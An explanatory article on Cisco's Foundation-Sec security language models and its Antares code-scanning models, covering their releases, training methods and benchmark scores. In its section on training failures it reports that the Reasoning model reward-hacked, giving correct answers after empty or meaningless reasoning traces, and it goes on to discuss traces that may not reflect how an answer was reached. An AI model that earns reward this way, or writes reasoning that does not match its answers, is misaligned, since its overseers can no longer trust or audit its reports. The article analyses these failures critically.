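# Cisco's Foundation-Sec Instruct and Reasoning models

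## The models and how to choose among them

Foundation-Sec is a family of small language models for cybersecurity made by Foundation AI, a group in the security division of the American networking company Cisco. Specialists who joined Cisco when it bought the AI security firm Robust Intelligence created the group. Each model has eight billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. By comparison, GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 753 billion. Cisco publishes the parameters, or weights, so people can download a model and run it on their own machines. Developers call such models "open-weight", whether or not the maker also publishes its data and training code.

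Organisations want a model of this kind mostly for practical reasons. Incident reports, logs and source code reveal how an organisation defends itself, and many companies forbid staff to send such material to an outside AI provider. Some networks are "air-gapped", meaning they have no internet connection, so they cannot use a cloud service. Cost also matters when software rather than a person sends the queries. *Antares* (Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues, 2026), a technical report on a later Cisco model family, points out that a program working in many steps multiplies the price and delay of each call. Cisco states that its chat model runs on a single high-memory graphics processor (GPU). The drawbacks are that the team has to host the model itself and that the model has no information about events after its training data end.

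### One task, three kinds of model

Much of the work these models do consists of translating between public catalogues:

- CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) lists individual known vulnerabilities, each under its own number.
- CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) lists the types of software mistake behind them. CWE-79, for instance, is cross-site scripting.
- CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rates how severe a vulnerability is, from 0 to 10.
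- MITRE ATT&CK, from the American non-profit MITRE, describes the tactics and techniques that attackers use.

An analyst who receives a new CVE usually wants to know its CWE, the type of mistake behind it, because this helps identify the fix and other places where programmers may have made the same mistake. Cisco uses this task as the sample prompt in its model card for the chat version, *Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct*, on Hugging Face, where it publishes the weights. The prompt concerns CVE-2015-10011, a flaw in OpenDNS's OpenResolve software, which did not clean up text before writing it to a log. The right answer is CWE-117, improper output neutralisation for logs, which lets an attacker who controls part of a log line forge entries.

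A base model only continues text. Given a question on its own, it may answer or continue with another question, since lists of questions are common in its training text. The usual remedy is to write the start of the answer ("The corresponding CWE is") and let the model finish the sentence.

A chat model treats the same question as a request and replies to it. Cisco's sample code allows up to 250 tokens (words or pieces of words).

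A reasoning model writes out a reasoning trace before it answers. It might note that the flaw concerns log output, compare CWE-117 with the broader CWE-116 (improper encoding or escaping of output), and choose the narrower entry. Cisco uses the same question in the Hugging Face model card for the reasoning version, *Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning*, but allows 1,024 tokens. Writing the trace takes time and computing on every question. It gives the analyst something to check, but a plausible trace can still end in a wrong answer.

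### Releases, promised and delivered

Foundation AI released the base model, Foundation-Sec-8B, on 28 April 2025, according to a copy of Cisco's model card published by the hosting company FriendliAI. Cisco built the model by further training Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 8B on about 5.1 billion tokens of threat intelligence, vulnerability records and incident-response documents. The token count comes from the model's listing on Featherless, another host.

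Cisco opened a private preview of the reasoning model in June 2025 and promised a public release "later this summer", but did not release it publicly until 28 January 2026. Instruct, the chat model, came out first, on 1 August 2025. Cisco says users of the base model had kept asking for something they could talk to like ChatGPT. A revision, Instruct 1.1, followed on 18 November 2025.

Cisco's record on its other promises is mixed. When it launched Instruct, it told users to expect soon a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of 16,000 tokens or more, function calling, inputs such as screenshots and packet captures, and two more models, a reasoning model with eight billion parameters and a model with seventy billion. The longer window arrived within four months and was well above the target, and the reasoning model was also released. Function calling, in which the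 model writes a structured request for other software to carry out, seems to have come with Instruct 1.1. Neither later model accepts screenshots, as both generate text only from text.

The seventy-billion-parameter model also seems not to have been released. Cisco did not mention it when it launched Reasoning or in its July 2026 post on new models. Vijay and colleagues, who survey security models in their report, cite only the eight-billion-parameter models from their own group. This suggests, but does not prove, that Cisco dropped or shelved the plan, so a buyer can't count on having a larger model to move up to.

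In April 2025 Cisco planned to open-source the pipeline it had used to train the base model, but its launch posts for Instruct and Reasoning offer weights and a "cookbook" of worked examples, with no training code. In June 2025 it also promised that in the coming months it would release a benchmark suite of security tasks defined by practitioners. The closest match is *Sec-ACE* (Yang and Karbasi, 2026), an open set of 1,294 challenges in 18 categories, published on 2 December 2026. They require AI agents to use tools on live systems, investigate intrusions and patch code, which a plain chat model cannot do without additional software.

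### The three follow-up models side by side

| | Instruct | Instruct 1.1 | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 1 August 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 28 January 2026 |
| Purpose | Chat and direct instructions | The same, over longer documents | Working through a problem before answering |
| Length | 4,096 tokens (training sequence) | 64k tokens (context window) | 32,768 tokens (training sequence) |
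| Data cutoff | 10 April 2025 | Not given in the host's listing | 10 April 2025 |
| Typical use | Short summaries, alert triage, sorting threats by ATT&CK technique | Long incident reports, threat-intelligence feeds | Threat models, attack paths, reviews of system design |

A 4,096-token window holds about 3,000 English words, at roughly three-quarters of a word per token, and the question, the material and the answer all have to fit in it. One alert with its context fits easily, but a full incident report may not. The short window was the main complaint that could be fixed in Instruct 1.1, which has a window sixteen times as long.

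The other changes in Instruct 1.1 are modest, going by Featherless' *Foundation-Sec-1.1-8B-Instruct* (2025). The three broad uses are the same as before: speeding up a security operations centre (the team that watches for attacks and investigates alerts), planning defences, and helping engineers. The largest gain over Meta's own chat model on security tests rises from 11 points to 13. Featherless marks tool calling as supported, a mark missing from its listing of the first version, *Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct* (2025). The mark reflects how Featherless serves the model as much as how Cisco trained it, so a team that needs tool calls should test them before building on them.

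The same caution applies to hosts' figures for context length, because a server may accept a long document that the model doesn't handle well. Featherless serves both versions of Instruct at 32k tokens. That is half the maximum for Instruct 1.1, but eight times the 4k-token length at which Cisco trained the first Instruct and which it advertised as that model's context window.

Reasoning came out nine months after the base model but has the same data cutoff, although Cisco wrote in its cards for the base model, Instruct and Reasoning that future versions would use updated data. By December 2026 that cutoff was almost twenty months in the past, and the training data of the models that share it doesn't cover CVEs published since. This matters less for naming a CWE, because the sample prompt already includes a description of the flaw and the model only has to classify it. An analyst can do the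 same with a new CVE by pasting in its description, but a model given only the number of a recent CVE has to guess. Cisco recommends connecting the models to current vulnerability databases and threat feeds.

Hugging Face is a better place to check the current line-up than Cisco's own models page, which in June 2026 still named only the base model and contained placeholder text.

### Antares, for finding the flaw in the code

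The Foundation-Sec models can answer questions about a weakness but cannot search a code repository for it by themselves. In July 2026, Cisco released two much smaller models for that task, Antares-350M and Antares-1B, with 350 million and one billion parameters. Cisco built them on IBM's Granite 4.0 models instead of Llama.

The user gives Antares a CWE number with its general description, such as CWE-78 (operating-system command injection), and read-only access to a repository. The model issues ordinary search commands, reads the files that look promising and tries a different search when one fails. After at most 15 commands in the standard set-up, it submits a ranked list of suspect files or reports that it found nothing. It does not identify the line, explain the flaw or repair it. Cisco says teams still need their other checks, including dependency analysis, secret scanning and expert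 review.

Cisco also wrote the test on which it judges Antares. The Vulnerability Localization Benchmark has 500 tasks from 290 real repositories, covering 147 types of weakness. Each task comes with the list of files that contain the flaw. Precision (P) is the share of the submitted files that are on the list, recall (R) is the share of the list that the model submitted, and the score for the task is

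F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If the flaw lies in two files and the model submits four, of which one is correct, precision is 0.25, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.33. Cisco averages F1 over all tasks and three runs.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 0.310 | 0.221 | 0.229 |
| Antares-3B (not released) | 0.303 | 0.221 | 0.223 |
| GPT-5.5, default setting | 0.305 | 0.211 | 0.221 |
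| Antares-1B | 0.262 | 0.224 | 0.209 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.226 | 0.186 | 0.186 |
| Antares-350M | 0.136 | 0.178 | 0.135 |
| Semgrep (rule-based scanner) | 0.091 | 0.155 | 0.086 |

A model with one billion parameters beat one with 753 billion, which supports Cisco's view that training on the exact task can outweigh size. Still, on an average task, about three quarters of the files Antares-1B submits are wrong, and it misses more than three quarters of the right ones. Results vary greatly with repository size. Antares-1B scores 0.843 on repositories below 100 kilobytes, though only 20 tasks are in that group. On the 223 tasks with repositories above 10 megabytes, GPT-5.5 outperforms the Antares models.

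The published scores also don't show how often Antares reports a flaw in code that has none, because every task they cover contains a flaw. The benchmark has a second phase with patched code, where the right answer is "nothing found", but Vijay and colleagues did not run it for their report. In *It can't say no?*, a discussion on Hugging Face, a user who tried something similar with Antares-1B on a local machine reports that the model named "vulnerable" files in every patched repository and never abstained in 20 runs. This was one small, informal test, but the result fits the training, because Cisco used repositories that all contained a known flaw and rewarded the model for not giving up too early. Until someone publishes a larger test, it is safest to use Antares where a team already has reason to think a flaw is present, and not to find out whether there is one.

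Cisco's strongest argument for Antares is cost. Vijay and colleagues ran the 500 tasks with Antares-3B in about 15 minutes on one rented H100, a data-centre GPU, for less than $1. GLM-5.2 took about 50 minutes and $12.50 through a paid service, and GPT-5.5 took about five hours and $141. SiliconANGLE, in *Cisco releases Antares, open-weight small models for locating code vulnerabilities* (2026), repeats Cisco's cost ratios of 15.2 and 172 but gives Antares's run time as about an hour instead of 15 minutes. The figure of less than $1 also assumes that the GPU is busy for all the time the team pays for. At $141 for 500 tasks, GPT-5.5 costs 28 cents per task, which is hardly a burden for a single investigation. The saving matters to a team that rescans its code with every change. The comparison is irrelevant to a team that may not send its code outside.

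The cost figures are for Antares-3B, the three-billion-parameter model, which the public cannot download. Cisco announced it in July as "coming soon". On the same day, Axios' *Cisco open-sources AI models for bug hunting* (2026) reported that the company was holding it back and planned to build it into its own security products. In an August interview, Cisco (2026) confirmed that the model was in house and that it wanted to share it with selected customers, because its ability to find flaws came close to that of the largest models. Cisco had not released it publicly by early December 2026. Access to the smaller models is also restricted, and Cisco reviews each request for *antares-350m* on Hugging Face by hand.

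### Which model for which job

Instruct 1.1 is the sensible default for most chat work. It serves the same purposes as the first Instruct, and its context window can hold a whole incident report. The first Instruct is still reasonable for short prompts, particularly if a team has already tested it and does not want to test another model.

Reasoning suits questions that require combining several facts, such as how an intruder could get from a web server to a database, or which of two weaknesses better explains a flaw. Cisco also reports that it scores higher than Instruct at matching CVEs to CWEs (0.753 against 0.692). For thousands of alerts that each need a single label, the traces may not be worth generating. The choice is harder for long documents, because Reasoning's context window is half the size of Instruct 1.1's and the trace takes up part of it.

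The base model is for teams that have their own labelled examples and intend to train it further, and other users have little reason to start with it.

Antares-1B is the first model to try for finding the file that contains a known type of flaw, preferably in a small repository. It runs on a laptop or workstation. Antares-350M fits on a phone, but it has lower precision, so someone has to read more wrongly flagged files. It can also speed up a larger Antares model by drafting tokens for that model to verify.

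## How Instruct and Reasoning were trained

Cisco trained Instruct and Reasoning separately, each from the base model. Its June 2025 preview post named the base model as Reasoning's starting point, but its January 2026 launch post described Reasoning as an extension of Instruct. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account and states that Cisco trained Reasoning from the base model and did not fine-tune an existing chat model. None of Instruct's training therefore carries over to Reasoning, so a team that has tested one model still has to test the other.

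### Instruct: examples, then preferences

Training for both models begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts, pair each with the answer they want, and adjust the model's parameters to make that answer more probable. For a prompt x and an answer made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training minimises

L = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where π is the probability the model gives to the next token. If the prompt asks for the weakness behind the OpenResolve flaw and the answer is "CWE-117", each pass makes the model a little more likely to reply that way. SFT is good at teaching a model to answer a question instead of continuing it. But it only shows the model answers to copy, so it cannot teach that one acceptable answer is better than another.

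For that, Cisco used direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Each example has a prompt x, a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋. The loss is

L = −log σ( β [ log(π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)) ] ).

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is a frozen copy, normally taken right after SFT. The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely training keeps the model to the frozen copy. Each ratio measures how much more likely an answer has become since this stage began, so the loss falls when the preferred answer gains more than the rejected one. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.626. Training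 has the strongest effect on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' gains, so the preferred answer can become less likely, provided the rejected one falls faster.

The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, then trains the chat model to produce answers that this model scores highly. DPO doesn't need the separate model. Cisco's Hugging Face card for Instruct lists "RLHF", but this seems to be a loose label for preference training, since both of Cisco's technical reports name DPO.

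Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) describe how they trained Instruct in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*. They relied on synthetic data, meaning examples that a model writes, and filtered it by rejection sampling (generating several answers and keeping only the good ones), grading examples by difficulty, and running automated checks for errors. People then compared the model's answers over several rounds, and the team used the results to improve its preference data.

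Weerawardhena and colleagues used fine-tuning to make the security facts in the base model accessible, rather than to teach it new ones. They based this decision on earlier research suggesting that a model fine-tuned on new knowledge becomes more likely to make things up. A common explanation is that such examples train the model to assert things it has no basis for, and that it then does the same on other questions.

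Their other reason was that, with a lot of security data in the mix, they found it hard to tell whether a model that did well on a security test had general ability or had practised similar questions. They audited public training sets for overlap with CTIBench, a set of threat-intelligence tests that includes RCM (root cause mapping), the task of matching a CVE to its CWE. In Primus-Reasoning, a public security dataset whose makers had drawn on CTIBench, they found exact matches for 83% of the RCM questions, so a model trained on it could score well on RCM from memory.

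Instruct seems to have lost little of the base model's knowledge during training. The two models scored about the same on three security tests when both received five worked examples with each question. The team left RCM out of this comparison because chat models tend to ignore the terse format of the examples, and it acknowledges that the three tests are a limited measure of what Instruct retained.

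### Reasoning, stage one: imitating worked answers

Reasoning also began with SFT, but every example contained a reasoning trace between two markers, followed by the answer. Yang and colleagues trained the model on about two million examples, going through the full set three times. They generated the examples with an agent they built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. About 540,000 of the examples (26.8%) covered security, including questions about CVEs, CWEs and ATT&CK. Mathematics and coding made up about a third, and the rest covered instruction-following, chat, science and safety.

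This recipe is hard to reconcile with the caution behind Instruct. The half a million security examples may only repeat what the base model already knew, but they certainly include question types that resemble those in the tests. Yang and colleagues partly address this with CWE-Prediction, a test that has the same format as RCM but uses more recent vulnerabilities.

At this stage, the model learns to imitate the agent's written reasoning, so it is not rewarded for reaching the right answer in a different way.

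### Stage two: rewarding right answers

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that receive a high reward more likely. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program to set the reward. For a CWE question, the program can compare the model's final answer with the reference answer and return 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

Yang and colleagues used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes five answers to the same prompt, and the program marks each right or wrong. Each answer then gets an advantage, which measures how it did compared with the others:

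A = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If three of the five answers are right, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.6) / 0.49, or about +0.82, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.6) / 0.49, or about −1.22. Training makes every token of the right answers more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely. If only one answer is right, its advantage rises to +2, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all five are right or all five are wrong, their scores are the same, so the model learns nothing from that prompt.

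Five answers per prompt is a small group for GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* used 64, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a general account of these methods, notes that GRPO usually needs many samples because an answer's advantage depends entirely on comparison with the others in its group. A small group takes less computing but wastes more prompts. If the model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, all five answers will be correct in 59% of groups, and the model will learn nothing from those groups.

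The full objective, which training maximises, is

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min( ρAᵢ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) − β·KL.

G is the number of answers, |oᵢ| is the length of answer i in tokens, and ρ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The clip keeps a single update from changing ρ too much. KL measures how far the model has drifted from the SFT version, and Yang and colleagues set its weight, β, to 0.02. They trained on the prompts twice, at one-twentieth of the SFT learning rate. Instruction-following made up 41.1% of this data, and the rest was security tasks and mathematics.

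### Gibberish and empty traces

The team reports two failures during training. On tasks where the model was weak, it tended to produce very long answers full of gibberish and repeated words. The harm from these answers depended on the averaging method. Suppose four answers have 100 tokens each and a fifth, which is gibberish, has 2,000. Averaging over all 2,400 tokens gives the gibberish 83% of the weight, while averaging within each answer first, as in the formula above, gives every answer 20%. In Cisco's runs, averaging over all tokens often made training break down, while averaging within each answer first kept it stable.

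Why it did so is less clear. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and two universities, adopted the token average to reduce the same gibberish. It argues that per-answer averaging gives each token of a long bad answer too little weight for training to suppress it. Yang and colleagues suspect that the token average needs to be combined with DAPO's other measures, such as a penalty for overlong answers. DAPO's published results are compatible with this. Its developers added the token average after the length penalty, and the system's score on a mathematics contest rose by just one point, from 41 to 42.

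Yang and colleagues also got stable training with Dr. GRPO, a variant that Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), Dr. GRPO removes the division by answer length, so the gibberish in the example would again have 83% of the weight. Since training was stable anyway, Cisco's explanation based on the gibberish's share of the weight can't fully account for the breakdown. Yang and colleagues do not say which of the two stable methods produced the released model.

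The other failure was an empty reasoning trace. The program checked only the final answer, and the model learned to give right answers after a meaningless trace or none. In one example from Yang and colleagues, the trace was just the word "No" for every prompt. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means the model earns the reward without doing what its developers wanted. *ReLaX* (2025), a paper on training reasoning models, presents checkable rewards as a way to avoid the reward hacking found in preference-based training. Checkable rewards do remove one cause, a reward model with errors that training can exploit. But Cisco's developers also wanted the model to show its reasoning, so the program could mark every answer correctly and still miss the problem.

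Yang and colleagues attribute the dropped traces to the loss function, which they say favours short outputs. Liu and colleagues describe the mechanism more exactly. GRPO divides an answer's advantage by its length, so short right answers are reinforced most per token. With an advantage of +0.82, a right answer of 100 tokens gets 0.0082 per token, and one of 1,000 tokens gets 0.00082. If this is correct, the per-answer averaging that limited the gibberish also encouraged the model to drop its trace. The effect may be mild, though. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same bias but calls its impact in GRPO "not very significant", because right and wrong answers roughly balance. It may have mattered more that the model could leave out the trace without losing any reward.

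Cisco addressed this with a format penalty. A program lowers the reward if either marker is missing or if the text between them is too short or too repetitive.

### Can an analyst audit the model?

Yang and colleagues argue that a visible reasoning trace lets security professionals audit the model's logic and build trust in its output. Cisco made the same argument at launch, writing that the model can explain both what it recommends and why. The model's training only weakly supports this argument.

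The format penalty can't check whether the trace is sound. A trace that misdescribes the flaw and argues at length for CWE-116 would still earn the full reward if it ended in the correct answer, CWE-117. Yang and colleagues themselves warn that a model might link a piece of evidence to the right ATT&CK technique through faulty reasoning, and that an analyst who believes the reasoning might then choose the wrong countermeasures.

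The penalty also doesn't show whether the trace produced the answer. Before it was added, the model was getting answers right with empty traces. Once the penalty made it write something, the model may have begun to use the trace, or it may have written plausible text around an answer it would have given anyway. Researchers can test for this by altering or shortening a trace and seeing whether the answer changes. They can also ask experts to grade the traces. Yang and colleagues report neither test, and their security benchmarks score only the last line of each response.

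An analyst can still check each claim in a trace, but this shows little about how the model reached its answer. Cisco is more careful in its Hugging Face model card than in its launch post, warning that the model can't verify the accuracy of its own output and asking for qualified people to review it.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

Yang and colleagues tested the model after SFT and again after reinforcement learning. The difference between the two sets of results is the best available evidence of what reinforcement learning added.

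| Test | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| RCM (CVE to CWE) | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| CWE-Prediction (the same task, newer flaws) | 64.4% | 70.4% |
| ATE (finding ATT&CK techniques in reports) | 39.4% | 49.1% |
| CTI-Reasoning (multi-step security questions) | 44.0% | 41.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 71.0% | 83.7% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 33.1% | 43.3% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA (combining facts from documents) | 24.4% | 60.5% |
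| HotpotQA (combining facts from documents) | 9.6% | 54.8% |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 82.3% | 79.9% |

The improvement in matching flaws to weaknesses is the most useful result for a security team, and it appears to come from the reward, not from the traces alone. After SFT the model already wrote traces, but it scored 69.5% on RCM, about the same as Instruct, which scored 69.2% in one of Cisco's test runs and 70.4% in another. The model improved by a similar amount on newer flaws, which makes it less likely that it had simply memorised RCM questions.

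The largest gains are on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, where each answer depends on several facts. Yang and colleagues did not train on these tests, and they take the gains as a sign that reinforcement learning develops general reasoning. But they also attribute the low scores before this stage mainly to weak instruction-following rather than a lack of knowledge or reasoning ability. If that explanation is right, much of the 45-point rise on HotpotQA came from answering in the expected form.

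The scoring makes this plausible. Both tests use F1, which here usually measures the overlap between the words of the model's answer and the reference answer. If the reference is one word and the model puts that word in a twenty-word sentence, precision is 0.05, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.095, almost exactly the model's average on HotpotQA after SFT. A model could therefore reason perfectly and still score under 10%, though this doesn't prove that the model was answering correctly in long sentences. The data for the second stage also leaned towards instruction-following, and the IFEval score rose by almost 13 points.

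CTI-Reasoning is a good test of whether reasoning improved generally, because Cisco wrote it to test multi-step reasoning about security and the model only has to pick one of four options. The score fell by 2.9 points. With 200 questions, that drop may be chance, but a general gain in reasoning should have raised the score. The rise on MATH is better evidence that some reasoning improved, although the training included mathematics. To separate the two explanations, Cisco could repeat the second stage without the instruction-following data, or have people grade the HotpotQA answers for correctness regardless of form. Until then, a team that wants to use Reasoning for attack paths or threat models should try it on its own cases first.

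### What Cisco has not disclosed

Outsiders can follow the method but cannot repeat either training run. For Reasoning, Yang and colleagues publish the main settings and the make-up of the data, but not the data itself, the programs that checked the answers or the size of the format penalty. The model card describes the training data as a mix of public and proprietary material but doesn't identify the public material.

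Cisco discloses much less about Instruct. Weerawardhena and colleagues explain their principles but don't give the number of examples or preference pairs, the value of β or the learning rate. Their report also predates Instruct 1.1, so it describes only the first version. The model card adds little beyond the optimiser, AdamW, which is a standard choice.

The missing training data matters most when judging the test scores. Weerawardhena and colleagues' audit showed that test questions can end up in training sets on a large scale, and nobody outside Cisco can run the same audit on the data used to train Instruct or Reasoning.

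## What the benchmark scores show

Most of the evidence for Instruct and Reasoning comes from CTIBench, which dates from 2024. Cisco uses four of its tasks:

- MCQA (multiple-choice question answering) has 2,500 questions with four options each, on subjects such as ATT&CK, American security standards and the EU's data protection law. The score is the share of right answers, and random guessing earns about 25%.
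- RCM, the task of matching CVEs to CWEs, has 1,000 descriptions. Only the exact entry counts, so in the OpenResolve example the broader CWE-116 would score zero.
- VSP (vulnerability severity prediction) has 1,000 CVE descriptions. The model fills in the eight parts of a CVSS rating, such as whether an attacker needs an account, and a program converts them into a severity score.
- ATE (attack technique extraction) asks for every ATT&CK technique in each of 60 texts from threat reports. The prompt includes the full list of technique numbers. The score is F1, pooled over all the texts.

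VSP scores need the most care. The formula is

score = 1 − |predicted severity − true severity| / 10.

Suppose CVSS rates a flaw 9.8 because it lets a remote attacker without an account read data, change it and shut the system down. A model that accounts only for the attacker reading data would rate it 7.5. That lowers the flaw from "critical" to "high", so a team might patch it later, but the model still scores 1 − 2.3/10 = 0.77. A script that always answered 7.5 would score at least 0.75 on every flaw with a true severity between 5 and 10.

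VSP scores that look close can reflect quite different average errors. In tests by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 0.903 and missed by about 1.0 point of severity on average. Reasoning scored 0.856 and missed by 1.4, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B chat model scored 0.811 and missed by 1.9.

### Instruct against two general models

Weerawardhena and colleagues compared Instruct with the same Llama chat model and with GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model that OpenAI released in July 2024.

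| Test | Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCM | 0.692 | 0.558 | 0.655 |
| MCQA | 0.644 | 0.617 | 0.672 |
| VSP | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.792 |
| CyberMetric-500 | 0.830 | 0.847 | 0.889 |
| SecBench | 0.685 | 0.723 | 0.803 |
| SecEval | 0.833 | 0.855 | 0.889 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.602 | 0.679 | 0.804 |

Instruct is clearly good at RCM, where it also beat Llama 3.1 70B (0.623). It scored lower than both models on CyberMetric, SecBench and SecEval, which are multiple-choice tests of broad security knowledge, and much lower than both on MMLU.

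Cisco describes these results more favourably in its Hugging Face card, claiming gains of 3 to 11 points over Llama "across security-specific benchmarks". The card's table shows a gain of 13.4 points on RCM, a gain of 2.7 on MCQA and a loss of 1.3 on VSP, and it leaves out the three knowledge tests. The figure of 11 matches the gain on AlpacaEval 2, which tests chat quality rather than security. This also affects the comparison with Instruct 1.1, whose advertised top gain of 13 points is no better than the first Instruct's gain on RCM.

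Weerawardhena and colleagues sorted the questions in common security benchmarks by topic and found far too many on application security, particularly in CTIBench, and too few on security operations and cloud security. The scores are therefore weak evidence that the models speed up work in a security operations centre, which is the first use Cisco lists for them.

### How large a gap has to be

Cisco attaches a ± figure to each security score, such as 75.3% ± 0.8 for Reasoning on RCM. This is the standard deviation over five runs on the same questions. It covers the randomness in the model's answers, but not the luck of which vulnerabilities ended up in the test. A standard error covers that:

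SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ),

where p is the score and n the number of questions. For 75.3% on 1,000 questions it is 1.4 points. For Reasoning's 41.1% on CTI-Reasoning, which has only 200 questions, it is 3.5 points, about twice the deviation that Cisco reports.

The standard error of the gap between two models' scores can be estimated as the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. A gap smaller than about twice that estimate could easily be chance. This rule is cautious when both models answer the same questions, since a hard question tends to lower both scores. A more exact figure requires knowing which questions each model got right, and Cisco's technical reports give only totals.

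By this rule, Instruct's lead over Llama on RCM is clearly significant, at more than six times its standard error. Its 3.7-point lead over GPT-4o-mini on the same task falls just short of the threshold. Instruct scores below Llama on all three knowledge tests, though each gap is within error. It also scores below GPT-4o-mini on those tests, by margins too large to attribute to chance.

### Reasoning's lead on matching flaws to weaknesses

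Yang and colleagues ran Reasoning and 16 other models on ten security tests. The table gives percentage scores for five of them. Qwen-3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a general reasoning model about the same size as Cisco's.

| Test | Questions | Reasoning | Instruct | Qwen-3-8B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCM | 1,000 | 75.3 | 70.4 | 54.2 | 68.4 | 72.8 |
| CWE-Prediction | 3,000 | 70.4 | 61.6 | 46.4 | 60.7 | 70.1 |
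| MCQA | 2,500 | 69.1 | 65.0 | 64.9 | 69.2 | 81.9 |
| VSP | 1,000 | 85.6 | 84.0 | 86.3 | 84.1 | 90.3 |
| ATE | 60 | 49.1 | 35.8 | 40.8 | 51.9 | 57.8 |
| CTI-Reasoning | 200 | 41.1 | 36.4 | 39.5 | 50.7 | 64.3 |
| MMLU-Security | 100 | 78.2 | 77.0 | 84.6 | 86.4 | 93.2 |
| CyberMetric-2000 | 2,000 | 84.3 | 84.7 | 90.3 | 93.0 | 94.1 |
| SecBench | 595 | 72.5 | 74.4 | 83.5 | 84.2 | 88.8 |
| SecEval | 1,225 | 84.8 | 82.9 | 88.6 | 90.6 | 92.3 |

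Reasoning has the highest RCM score of all the models tested. It leads GPT-5 by 2.5 points, but the cautious rule gives a standard error of 2.0, so the lead could be luck. Because both models answered the same questions, the standard error may be smaller, depending on how often one model was right where the other was wrong. If that happened on 10% of questions, the standard error is 1.0 and the lead is convincing, but at 20% it is 1.4 and the lead is still in doubt. On CWE-Prediction, the same task with newer flaws, the two models are effectively level, with a gap of 0.3 points.

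Even if the model only ties GPT-5, that is a strong result for a model that runs on one graphics processor. Its leads of 21 and 24 points over Qwen-3-8B are too large to attribute to error. An analyst can still expect the wrong CWE for about one in four descriptions.

### "On par" with a model nine times the size

Yang and colleagues write that Reasoning performs "on par" with Llama 3.3 70B. It scores higher on three of the ten tests (RCM, CWE-Prediction and VSP), ties on MCQA and scores lower on six. Three of the six losses are uncertain. MMLU-Security has too few questions to confirm an 8-point gap, ATE's 60 texts are too few to confirm a small difference, and the loss on CTI-Reasoning is just inside the threshold. The losses on CyberMetric, SecBench and SecEval are clear, at 6 to 12 points.

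The comparison with Qwen-3-8B is more awkward for Cisco because a team could run either model on the same hardware. Reasoning and Qwen-3-8B each score higher on five of the tests. Qwen-3-8B leads on VSP and on all four tests of general security knowledge, including by 11 points on SecBench. Yang and colleagues call Reasoning state-of-the-art among models with eight billion parameters, which is true for naming a CWE but not for answering general security questions.

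Part of the explanation is that Cisco built on an older model, Llama 3.1 8B. Meta's chat version of that model scored 85.1% on CyberMetric and 74.9% on SecBench, slightly above Reasoning on both. So Cisco's training on billions of tokens of security text, and the training that followed, seem not to have raised scores on these two tests. A team that mostly wants a local assistant for general security questions should try Qwen-3-8B or a newer general model alongside Cisco's.

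Cisco's Hugging Face card for Reasoning does not show this. It lists results for only four tests, none from the knowledge group, and claims performance better than or on par with GPT-5-Nano, OpenAI's smallest GPT-5 model. In the full tables, Reasoning and GPT-5-Nano also each score higher than the other on five of the ten tests.

### General tests

For tasks outside security, Yang and colleagues write that Reasoning matches or exceeds Instruct on eight of ten tests. It scores higher on four.

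| Test | Reasoning | Instruct | Gap | Standard error of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat quality) | 62.6 | 33.1 | +29.5 | 0.9 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA (combining facts) | 60.5 | 45.4 | +15.1 | 4.5 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 69.9 | 66.7 | +3.2 | 0.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.3 | 66.0 | +2.3 | 0.6 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 31.7 | 31.9 | −0.2 | 3.1 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 43.3 | 43.6 | −0.3 | 1.0 |
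| HumanEval (writing code) | 79.9 | 82.3 | −2.4 | 4.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.7 | 86.1 | −2.4 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.3 | 84.8 | −2.5 | 1.5 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 54.8 | 58.4 | −3.6 | 4.5 |

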